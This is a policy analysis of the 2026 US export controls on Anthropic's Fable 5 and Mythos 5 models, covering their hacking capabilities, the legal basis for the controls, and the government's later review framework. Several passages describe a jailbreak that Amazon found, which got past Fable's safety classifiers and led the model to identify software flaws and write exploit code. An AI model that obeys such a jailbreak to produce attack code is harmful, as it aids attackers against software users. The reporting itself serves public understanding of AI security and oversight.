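A second test covered about a thousand open-source projects. The researchers ran each model once at each of roughly 7,000 points where the software takes in data, and graded the worst crash from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control over what the program does next). The older model, Opus 4.6, reached grade 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached grade 5 on ten fully patched targets, a low rate for about 7,000 runs.

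Outsiders had to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic withheld the details of flaws that developers had not yet patched, which were more than 99% of the total. For some of these, it published cryptographic fingerprints that would let it prove later what it had found. Security contractors hired by Anthropic checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Those 198 weren't a random sample, because Anthropic sent the contractors the flaws that looked most severe first.

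On 17 April Dario Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the Treasury and other agencies wanted access to Mythos Preview, and one worry was that hackers could use such a model to break into the financial system. Both sides called the meeting productive and kept it separate from Anthropic's court fight with the Pentagon. The White House said they discussed "shared approaches and protocols" and that it would hold similar talks with other AI companies (Arab News, *White House and Anthropic CEO discuss working together*).

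### The order of 2 June

By late May the White House had an executive order ready to sign, but it abruptly postponed the signing. On 2 June Trump signed a version that Lennett describes as nearly identical in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR identifies two notable differences. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other partners. The signed order allows 30, though some in the industry had pushed for 14. Trump also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the agencies must consult.

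Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer can voluntarily ask whether its model qualifies, let the government examine it early, and work with officials to choose the first outside users. Agencies had 60 days to design the scheme, so it did not exist when Anthropic released its next models a week after the order.

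Under section 3(c) of Trump's order, nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing new AI models. But section 5(a) preserves any authority that agencies already have by law. The order therefore created no new licensing power and left Commerce's existing powers in place. It does not mention export controls, and anyone who read only section 3(c) would have had little reason to expect the government to impose them ten days later.

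### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of trusted partners. Smaller AI systems called classifiers scanned Fable's conversations for requests that might help a hacker and passed those requests to an older, weaker model. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, but Fortune (2026) reported that in early data at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable.

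The US government had helped test these safeguards before the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had also approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote that his department had worked to "analyze and approve Fable 5" in the two weeks before 30 June, which suggests he did not regard the earlier testing as approval.

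On Thursday 11 June, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, raised concerns with the White House that users could get around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers of computing power. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) treats a phone call from Jassy as the trigger for what followed. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026) adds reported concerns about Chinese access. Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice on security risks, so it is unclear whether Amazon or the White House contacted the other first.

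Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak. Anthropic later said the jailbreak led Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Officials and Anthropic disagree about much of what happened next. The officials' version comes mainly from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, and NDTV's summary of the Politico article, *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents Anthropic's version alongside that of David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser.

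| Point in dispute | Officials and Sacks | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| When talks began | Officials spent about 24 hours seeking a voluntary withdrawal, including hours of talks early on Friday | The government called at 1 pm on Friday |
| Reaching Amodei | He was unavailable because he was at a wellness retreat | The retreat story is "absolutely false"; officials first asked for him around noon and had him on the phone within 75 minutes |
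| What officials asked for | Fix the flaw or withdraw the model; the company refused | Take both models down within 90 minutes because of an unspecified "national security threat" |
| How serious the jailbreak was | It made a cyber weapon operable | It exposed a few minor flaws that were already known |

These accounts can be partly reconciled. Officials may have spent Friday morning talking to other people at Anthropic, which says it made senior staff available to them while Amodei was out of reach. The disagreement over the refusal is harder to resolve. Anthropic may have examined the evidence and declined to act, or it may have had too little evidence to judge. In its statement that evening, the company complained that the government had provided only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, although it had by then reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

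Once officials reached Amodei, he joined three calls with about half a dozen of them, including Lutnick, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm. The law firm Spencer Fane writes that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the order, but Axios' source said that deadline was set in the 1 pm call. Anthropic says the order took effect immediately.

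Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reproduces this wording from Bloomberg, which saw the letter. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. Late that evening Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

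### Why everyone lost access

The order applied to foreign persons inside the United States as well as to customers abroad. A "foreign person" is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have cut off customers abroad but not a French student in Boston, because an internet address doesn't show a person's citizenship or residency status, or where an organisation is incorporated. Anthropic said in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable the models for all customers to be sure of complying. It later explained that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

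Corporate customers made this harder. An American bank might have had hundreds of employees using Fable, and Anthropic would have had to know which of them were foreign. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein pointed out that this could keep some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards from working on the model.

Anthropic could have applied for licences, but the regulation that Lutnick cited carries a presumption of denial. Reddie (2026) suggests in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that shutting the models down may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, since a total shutdown put more pressure on the government than a partial one would have. But the company's practical explanation is well supported. When Commerce partly relaxed the order two weeks later, it exempted both approved organisations,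 which it named, and their foreign employees, so nobody had to check individual nationalities.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, the tool that had stopped Nvidia's H20 sales in 2025. These letters normally concern dealings with particular foreign parties, and Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented. In an analysis on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown identifies the two provisions Lutnick relied on.

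The first is 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). It directs the Commerce Department to control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. It also allows interim controls by letter. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

The power applies only to technology that the government has already identified through an interagency process. Officials must consider whether other countries are developing the technology and whether a control would work, and they must allow a period for public comment. They could not have completed these steps for a model released three days earlier. Commerce would have to argue that the process had already identified a broader category that included Fable. BIS's 2018 request for comments covered natural language processing, but requesting comments on a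 technology does not amount to identifying it.

Section 4817 also forbids Commerce to control anything protected by section 1702(b), a separate law that shields "informational materials" from restriction. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that Fable and its answers are informational materials.

The second ground is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It lets BIS require a licence for specific exports if there is an "unacceptable risk" that they will go to military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela, and embargoed states such as Iran and North Korea. BIS does not have to show that anyone has already diverted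 an export.

A "military-intelligence end user" is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed forces. The "end use" must involve developing, operating or maintaining military items that support such an organisation. Reuters reported that Lutnick wrote of this risk, while Bloomberg, which saw the same letter, said he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both reports can be right, because he could assert the risk that the regulation requires without giving evidence for it.

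Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give that assertion a factual basis. Much of the public record of those abilities came from Anthropic. Mayer Brown considers the order's scope a bigger problem, because the regulation concerns a short list of countries and Lutnick restricted access for foreigners from every country. Commerce could reply that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from Canada. That is a fair argument for controlling anonymous accounts, but a weak one for locking out a British engineer who works at Anthropic.

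### Is answering a prompt an export?

Both grounds also depend on counting a foreigner's use of a model as an export by the company, even though the weights stay where they are. According to Rozenshtein, the government might be controlling the weights, the model's answers, or any use of the running model.

Export control law applies most clearly to the models' weights, but ordinary users never receive those. A control on weights would therefore affect few people other than Anthropic's foreign employees who work with them directly.

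The models' answers are a more promising basis for applying export controls to users. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If Fable explained to a foreigner how to build an export-controlled hacking tool, that answer might count as an export. But most of Fable's answers have nothing to do with controlled items, and Lutnick restricted the models as a whole without saying which controlled items they would help anyone make.

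The remaining possible basis for the order is use of the model, but BIS's own past positions count against it. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that letting a customer use software over a network is not an export if no software or technology is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the BIS website. In a 2016 rule, BIS also explained that potential access to technology alone is not a "release" of it, because the person hasn't learned anything about how it works. A Fable user sees neither the weights nor the code. The House of Representatives evidently thought existing law fell short too, since it voted in January to give BIS power over remote access.

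The government's best reply may be that access gives away part of the technology if a Chinese laboratory can copy Fable's abilities from its answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic has accused several Chinese laboratories of doing this with its models. The Harvard Law Review essay answers with an analogy from ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's human-readable source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The analogy works for foreigners inside the country but is weaker for users abroad, because the exclusion applies only to deemed exports.

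Rozenshtein called the legal authority for the order plausible, while the Harvard essay called it "novel and uncertain". They differ partly because Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and had to guess which provisions Commerce had used and how far the order went. Based on the published text, the order looks legally defensible as applied to foreign employees who handle the weights, but doubtful for nearly everyone else it affected.

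### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily after the shutdown, including at the Commerce Department on 15 June. The day before, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, had asked the government to lift the restrictions.

Anthropic mainly argued that Fable had added nothing new. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. This is Hoefer's test of incremental risk. It would not have satisfied an official who thought that a model with Fable's underlying abilities should have no known hole in its safeguards, however small. Anthropic also ran these comparisons itself, and in its first statement, on 12 June, it had mentioned only the discovery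 of minor flaws and not the code for exploiting one.

Commerce first eased the controls on 26 June, when Lutnick cited "significant progress" and let a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the list at more than 100 US companies, agencies and other institutions. The controls stayed in place for every other organisation and for Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce eased controls on the version with fewer safeguards first, presumably because it could choose who used Mythos 5, whereas with Fable 5 it had to rely on what the model would refuse to do.

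Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more routine programming work. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the new safeguards and the ones in place when Lutnick imposed the controls. Anthropic says they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

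On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. He did not publicly explain how those risks had changed since 12 June.

DW, citing a letter that Reuters had seen, lists what Anthropic agreed to do in return:

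- look for security risks and deal with them proactively;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer and more specific. The company promised to give government testers earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, and to have its staff work alongside them. It also promised to provide computing power for government research and to share its reports on misuse before publishing them.

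Much of this resembles the voluntary scheme Trump had ordered on 2 June, which agencies were still designing. Anthropic's version carried a penalty, because Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if the company broke its commitments or if circumstances changed.

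## Did Anthropic's own warnings bring about those controls?

Anthropic's warnings brought about the controls only in part. In April, the company announced that it had built a model too dangerous to release widely. The announcement drew senior officials' attention to Anthropic's models, and in June officials used the company's own language against it. But the government imposed no export control for 66 days after the announcement. By the time it acted, officials had come to distrust Anthropic over who was getting access to Mythos, and Amazon had reported a way around Fable's safeguards.

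Lutnick's letter did not explain the restrictions, so the evidence for the government's motives comes from what people said around and after the event, mostly anonymously. The main named source is David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who still co-chaired a presidential advisory council. Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fearmongering" the previous autumn (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). His account was also second-hand. In the opening of his 13 June post, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he offers what he believes to be true after talking to people inside and outside government.

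### What the April announcement set in motion

Before Mythos, the administration had ordered all agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology because of a dispute over military use, as Associated Press' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reports. The White House had even considered an executive order to remove the company from government systems entirely, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Then agencies began testing Mythos alongside other companies' most advanced cyber models, and the White House started to repair the relationship. Tech Brew's *Washington just can’t quit Anthropic* (2026) saw signs of a truce in Amodei's April meeting at the White House. The model and the announcement improved Anthropic's standing at first.

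Anthropic's warnings also affected policy. In Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, Cai and Haslett report that the model's debut started a series of meetings between Amodei and senior officials, which led to discussions about regulating advanced models and eventually to the executive order of 2 June. Herrera and Nolan add that Bessent led the response to Mythos, largely because of the threat to the financial system. This is good evidence that Anthropic put a subject on the government's agenda.

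Officials soon had test results of their own, so it is harder to tell whether they were reacting to the announcement or to the model. On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that the model had got into nearly all of the government's classified systems within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency (NSA). *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) cites an anonymous official who confirmed that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had run such tests. The official said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment.

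Warner's claim is therefore second-hand and stronger than what the official described. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* still called it the most cited explanation for the speed and severity of the government's action. No official quoted on the reasons for the controls mentioned the tests directly. The closest was an administration official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, who said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. An official who knew the test results might well have said that.

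If the NSA had watched Mythos find security holes in government systems, it had reason to worry regardless of what Anthropic published. The agencies ran the tests through Project Glasswing, the restricted-access programme Anthropic set up because it considered the model dangerous. But Anthropic could have arranged the tests without a public announcement, just as it had privately briefed officials on its biological weapons results in 2023.

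The April announcement wasn't enough by itself to produce a control. For two months, officials treated Mythos as something to share carefully. They reviewed and approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that Anthropic wanted to give access. They would hardly have done that if they had seen the announcement as a reason to keep the model from foreigners.

### How officials used Anthropic's language in June

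In his post, Sacks wrote that Anthropic had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, and was now putting its consumer product ahead of safety. He argued that a jailbreak that lets people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. He relied on the word "cyberweapon" and largely didn't address what the jailbreak had enabled anyone to do.

Anthropic replied that it wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but under a statute. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company asks for a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" and says the order did not meet that standard. Supporting a licensing law is consistent with objecting to this order, which came in a letter on a Friday evening without an explanation.

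Cai and Haslett also report that officials had heard Amodei compare the dangers of Anthropic's technology to those of a nuclear bomb, and were baffled when he wouldn't take the model down. This account comes from one anonymous senior White House official, who had an interest in defending the order and gave no date or setting for the comparison. The comparison probably isn't the remark Amodei made in January about arming North Korea, since that was about chip sales.

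If the official's account is right, the people making the decision knew of Amodei's warning beforehand, so the warning passes the hoop test. But that is only weak evidence that it influenced them. Officials would probably have repeated the comparison to reporters whether it had persuaded them or they just found it quotable.

The warning may have had more effect on how officials judged Amodei's behaviour. In the calls on 12 June, Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow and asked for more time and information. Most software companies would normally respond to a bug report that way, but because Amodei had talked about nuclear bombs, it could sound as if he had never meant his warning. One person familiar with the government's thinking told Cai and Haslett that the crux was Anthropic's "lack of seriousness". A Washington technology policy expert quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's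 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* similarly said that the administration will take a tough stance if a company leads the conversation on AI safety and then seems reluctant to deal with a safety concern.

People close to Anthropic reject the premise and say the company never refused to fix anything.

Several commentators thought Anthropic had brought the controls on itself. Siegler, in *Regulation for Thee, Not for Me*, invoked the proverb "be careful what you wish for." Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* that a company that markets its product through fear makes the government more likely to agree and restrict it. Ng did not think Anthropic had built anything like a bomb. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* asked why Anthropic would fight a government that was doing what the company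 claimed to want.

The stronger version of this criticism is that Anthropic had written the government's legal case. It has some merit, because Mayer Brown thought that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Lutnick's order a factual basis, and much of that record came from Anthropic. But the regulation Lutnick cited requires a risk that exports will reach the military intelligence services of particular countries. Anthropic's test results were evidence of what the models could do, but for evidence of who would get hold of them, officials needed the jailbreak or the dispute over Anthropic's customers. Since the letter gave no evidence, there is no way to know whether Commerce relied on Anthropic's publications at all.

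In *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought it crazy to see the controls as a response to Anthropic saying its models were dangerous, rather than to the models being dangerous. Mowshowitz added that supporting some regulation doesn't oblige anyone to support all of it. That is plainly right, but the first claim is harder to sustain, because Mowshowitz also accepted that this particular jailbreak probably added no new danger. If so, the danger revealed that week can't explain the order. Something else must have made officials take a small finding so seriously, and Anthropic's warnings are one possible cause.

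### The quarrel over who had Mythos

Another possible cause is a dispute that began before Fable came out. Two anonymous White House officials described it to the Washington Post, whose story ran in The Spokesman-Review as *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust — and then its flagship product*. After officials had approved the 111 organisations, Anthropic disclosed that about 50 more had already received access to Mythos. The officials said the company took days to identify the additional organisations, and that senior officials began considering export controls as a way to get the technology back. One of the additional organisations was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China.

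Wired identified the company as SK Telecom, in an article that survives in AI News' copy, *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic’s Mythos Controversy* (2026). SK Telecom told a Korean newspaper that it had no ties to China. Wired found no sign of large operations there, though other companies in the SK Group have extensive Chinese business. SK Telecom invested $100 million in Anthropic in 2023, so Anthropic was giving a sensitive tool to one of its shareholders.

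A person close to Anthropic told the Post that the company did not withhold the name and had shared it with national security partners. Both sides agree that Anthropic cut off SK Telecom soon after officials asked, but they disagree about whether the government threatened export controls at that point. Axios' *They screwed us* reports that the White House says it did, about two weeks before the June order. Anthropic's side says the first threat came on 12 June. Officials may have discussed controls among themselves without telling the company, but the White House claims that the government actually made a threat.

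Only one of the Post's two officials said that the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA wanted to go ahead with export controls while others in the administration urged caution. This is the story's most important detail because, if accurate, it means powerful agencies already supported a control before anyone had found a jailbreak in Fable. Herrera and Nolan repeat the claim about the NSA but credit it to the Post, so they don't independently confirm it.

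*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one anonymous person who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. It was unclear which group this was, how it got in and what the White House based its suspicion on. Anthropic said that officials hadn't raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. A day later, Nolan summarised the claim as a suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had used Amazon's jailbreak, but Albergotti had not reported that the group used it.

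The two stories may well describe the same event, since someone who had heard only part of the SK Telecom dispute could easily have concluded that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The SK Telecom account deserves far more weight because it has several sources and Anthropic confirms part of it. A person close to Anthropic told Wired that Lutnick's letter mentioned neither China nor SK Telecom, although the regulation Lutnick cited covers Chinese military intelligence.

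Anthropic's warning probably contributed to this quarrel indirectly. The Post says companies around the world were clamouring for Mythos after Anthropic warned that it could greatly strengthen hackers. Herrera and Nolan describe panic among foreign governments and businesses that wanted the model to protect their own software. Anthropic responded by giving more of them access, and it lost the White House's trust over some of those additions. The warning could have this effect even if no American official believed it. Still, Anthropic chose whom to give access and when to tell the government.

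### Amazon's report and Amazon's interests

Amazon's report of the jailbreak was the immediate trigger for the controls. Officials, Sacks and people familiar with both companies largely agree on this, which makes it the best-supported step in the sequence of events. They disagree about how the report reached the White House and what it proved.

Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that the government learned of the jailbreak from Amazon almost by accident. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak and promptly told Anthropic. Jassy then mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Bessent. But Cai and Haslett's source says Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. If so, officials may already have been looking for a reason to act.

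According to a White House official, the administration checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt it had "proof". It isn't clear what the NSA confirmed. Nobody disputes that the technique got past Fable's safeguards in some cases, so confirming that would have added little. The dispute was over whether the technique gave attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere. If the Post is right that the NSA already wanted export controls, the agency was not a neutral judge.

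Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five companies they didn't name had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. Anthropic understood that the government had seen a single potential jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. TechSpot reports that Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed the research and agreed with Anthropic's assessment. Stamos was also the first signatory of the letter that asked the government to lift the controls.

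Amazon had mixed interests. It competes with Anthropic in AI, but it has also invested at least $13 billion in the company and supplies much of its computing power. Anthropic had just filed to go public, and a ban on its best models threatened the value of Amazon's stake, so hurting Anthropic this way would have put Amazon's own investment at risk. As a large cloud provider, Amazon also had an ordinary reason to worry about a model that might help people attack its customers. A competitive motive is still possible, but no published evidence supports one.

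Jassy also told Bessent that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. Mowshowitz speculated that somebody in Washington had confused this general concern with the specific jailbreak, which is consistent with the government restricting only one company.

Amazon's report was private and concerned another company's product, so it doesn't count as a warning in the sense used here. Yet the government acted about a day after receiving it, whereas Anthropic's own much more dramatic announcement had led to two months of meetings. One likely reason is that officials could take specific action on a flaw in a product already on sale.

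### Was it revenge for the Pentagon dispute?

Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had wanted the right to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. When they failed to agree, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never applied to an American business. The designation barred military contractors from using Anthropic's models in their Pentagon work. Anthropic sued, and a court temporarily blocked the sanctions.

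There was personal hostility too. AInauten's *White House casts doubt on Pentagon-Anthropic reconciliation*, which summarizes an Axios report, describes a memo in which Amodei told staff that Trump disliked the company for not giving him "dictator-style praise". An administration official responded that nobody could be sure Claude wasn't secretly carrying out "Dario's agenda". AEI's *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War* found that the Pentagon had allowed itself 180 days to renegotiate contracts but designated Anthropic a risk after only 53. Since the administration had already rushed to use an unfamiliar power against Anthropic earlier that year, it is a serious possibility that the June order was retaliation.

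Sacks wrote that the earlier disputes had nothing to do with the export control, and a White House official told Axios the same. These denials are weak evidence, since officials would have made them whether or not the disputes played a part.

The events of the spring are better evidence that the controls were not revenge. The White House had spent weeks rebuilding its relationship with Anthropic, and it approved the company's first list of foreign partners. "Some of us said it was time to give them a chance", an administration official told Axios, adding that those people now felt Anthropic had "screwed" them. The controls ended after 18 days, in return for commitments on testing and security. If officials had mainly wanted to win the Pentagon dispute, they would have had good reason to demand concessions on military use as well, but the published terms contain none.

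Officials' complaints, however, went well beyond Fable's safety. Some objected that Anthropic had enlisted a cybersecurity expert they considered a "radical Democrat". One told the Post that the company had failed to comply with the voluntary testing scheme in Trump's executive order, although that scheme didn't exist yet. But Fox Business cites multiple sources who say the government had told Anthropic that Fable would be the order's first test case. Officials also complained that they had asked for Anthropic's technical experts on Friday morning, but the experts didn't reach Washington until Sunday night. Anthropic responds that its senior staff had been meeting officials online all weekend.

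Outsiders were unsure of the motive. The digital rights group EFF, which has filed briefs against the Pentagon's sanctions, left open whether the June order was another punishment or a misguided security measure. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, couldn't tell whether it was an attack specifically on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about security. Most plausibly, old resentment made officials readier to assume the worst about Anthropic and choose a harsh remedy, but would not have produced the order without the events of June.

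### Why only Anthropic?

Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws that Fable had found during Amazon's demonstration. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new frontier models. Yet the Commerce Department did not restrict GPT-5.5. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because they hadn't passed the level Mythos had reached. The official said any future model that did would have to go through the government before release.

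Both claims can be true, because Anthropic was comparing the particular flaws in the demonstration, while the official was comparing what the models could do without safeguards. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post explained why the first comparison might not settle the matter. If a technique gets something harmless past Fable's safeguards, an attacker might use it to get something that no other model could provide.

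The official's claim is difficult to check. Anthropic's April tests compared Mythos Preview with an older Anthropic model, not with a competitor's. The classified test that Trump had ordered wasn't ready, and the government hadn't published a threshold. More than 100 cybersecurity experts wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Many of them regularly used other models for security work, but they were also campaigning to have the order lifted. Agencies had been testing several companies' cyber models since the spring and may have had good grounds for ranking Mythos first, but they did not release the results.

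The order's scope somewhat supports the official's explanation. It did not cover Anthropic's weaker models, including Opus 4.8, which an administration trying to punish the company could have restricted too. But losing its flagship model was enough to punish a company about to sell shares.

A fair test of whether Anthropic suffered for its candour would compare it with a competitor that had an equally capable model but had said little about its dangers. There may have been no such competitor in June 2026. If the official was right, the developer that had given the strongest warnings about its model also had the most dangerous one, so either the warnings or the model's capability could explain why the government targeted it.

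Anthropic's warnings seem more likely to have affected how fast and how harshly the government acted than whether it would ever have restricted a model like Mythos. If Anthropic had released Mythos in April without any alarming announcement, government agencies would probably still have tested it, and Amazon might still have found a jailbreak. But Bessent would not have spent two months leading a response to Mythos, and there might have been no restricted list of partners to argue over. A control could still have come eventually, although probably not within a day or so of a phone call.

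The Post reports that officials decided to ask Trump to authorise the controls. Any briefing they prepared for him would be the most useful document to see. A briefing based on Anthropic's publications would greatly strengthen the case that the warnings mattered, while one based on the NSA's tests and the SK Telecom dispute would weaken it.

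## What changed for other developers, and for what companies disclose?

On 26 June 2026, the day the Commerce Department began to ease its controls on Anthropic, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and gave it to only about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the release at the government's request. According to Quartz, the request came from two White House offices, and Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access one customer at a time.

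OpenAI had planned an open launch. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them. But it said cooperating was the surest way to a wide release within weeks. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, and no export control on GPT-5.6 has become public. But OpenAI had just seen the government take Anthropic's best models off the market. De Mooy (2026) suggests in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that developers probably complied because they expected resisting to be worse for them than complying. That would explain why OpenAI complied despite objecting in public.

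The episode also bears on whether Anthropic suffered for its candour. OpenAI said that Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, while writing about a third as much text. Its announcement was much calmer than Anthropic's in April. OpenAI said Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out whole attacks, and that in tests on two web browsers it found bugs but did not build a complete working attack by itself.

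Officials restricted GPT-5.6 anyway. This supports the official who said in June that any model reaching Mythos's level would have to go through the government, and suggests that capability mattered more than the tone of the announcement. But the comparison relies on OpenAI's own tests, and the two decisions weren't independent. Anthropic's April announcement had started the discussions that led to the June executive order, so its warning may have helped restrict a competitor's model.

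### The voluntary framework

On 3 August a White House official said agencies had finished the voluntary review scheme Trump ordered in June but would not publish it. The next day, officials went through it with companies including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

Most of what is known about the terms comes from people who were briefed on those meetings and spoke to Axios. A "covered" model is a closed model that has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. The exact threshold is classified, and officials share it with developers "as appropriate", according to The Next Web. During a review of up to 30 days, the developer would have to limit its employees' access to the model,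 keep it in a high-security environment and log who used it. Officials from several agencies would carry out the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

Open models are exempt, as they were under the AI Diffusion Rule. A developer could therefore avoid review by publishing its model's weights, and nobody could recall them afterward. But few companies would give away their most valuable product to avoid a month's delay.

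The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued when agencies did not produce it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government then declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with the group. On 30 October, officials said that all 30 records they had found, totaling 60 pages, were exempt from disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) uses the government's index to list the records, which include the seven-page framework.

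The government cited national security, among other grounds. But in August the White House official had acknowledged that the framework was unclassified, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026).

Even without the documents, the index is useful because it describes 28 of the records as messages, dated from 25 June to 17 September, telling AI companies which partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials were therefore choosing who could use new models five weeks before the framework existed, and they were still doing so after it was finished. This is good evidence that the government's control over releases outlasted its dispute with Anthropic.

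### Does this amount to licensing?

The administration says developers take part by choice. The June order disclaims any mandatory licence for releasing a model, and White House spokesman Kush Desai said the government was "collaborating with AI industry leaders" in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*.

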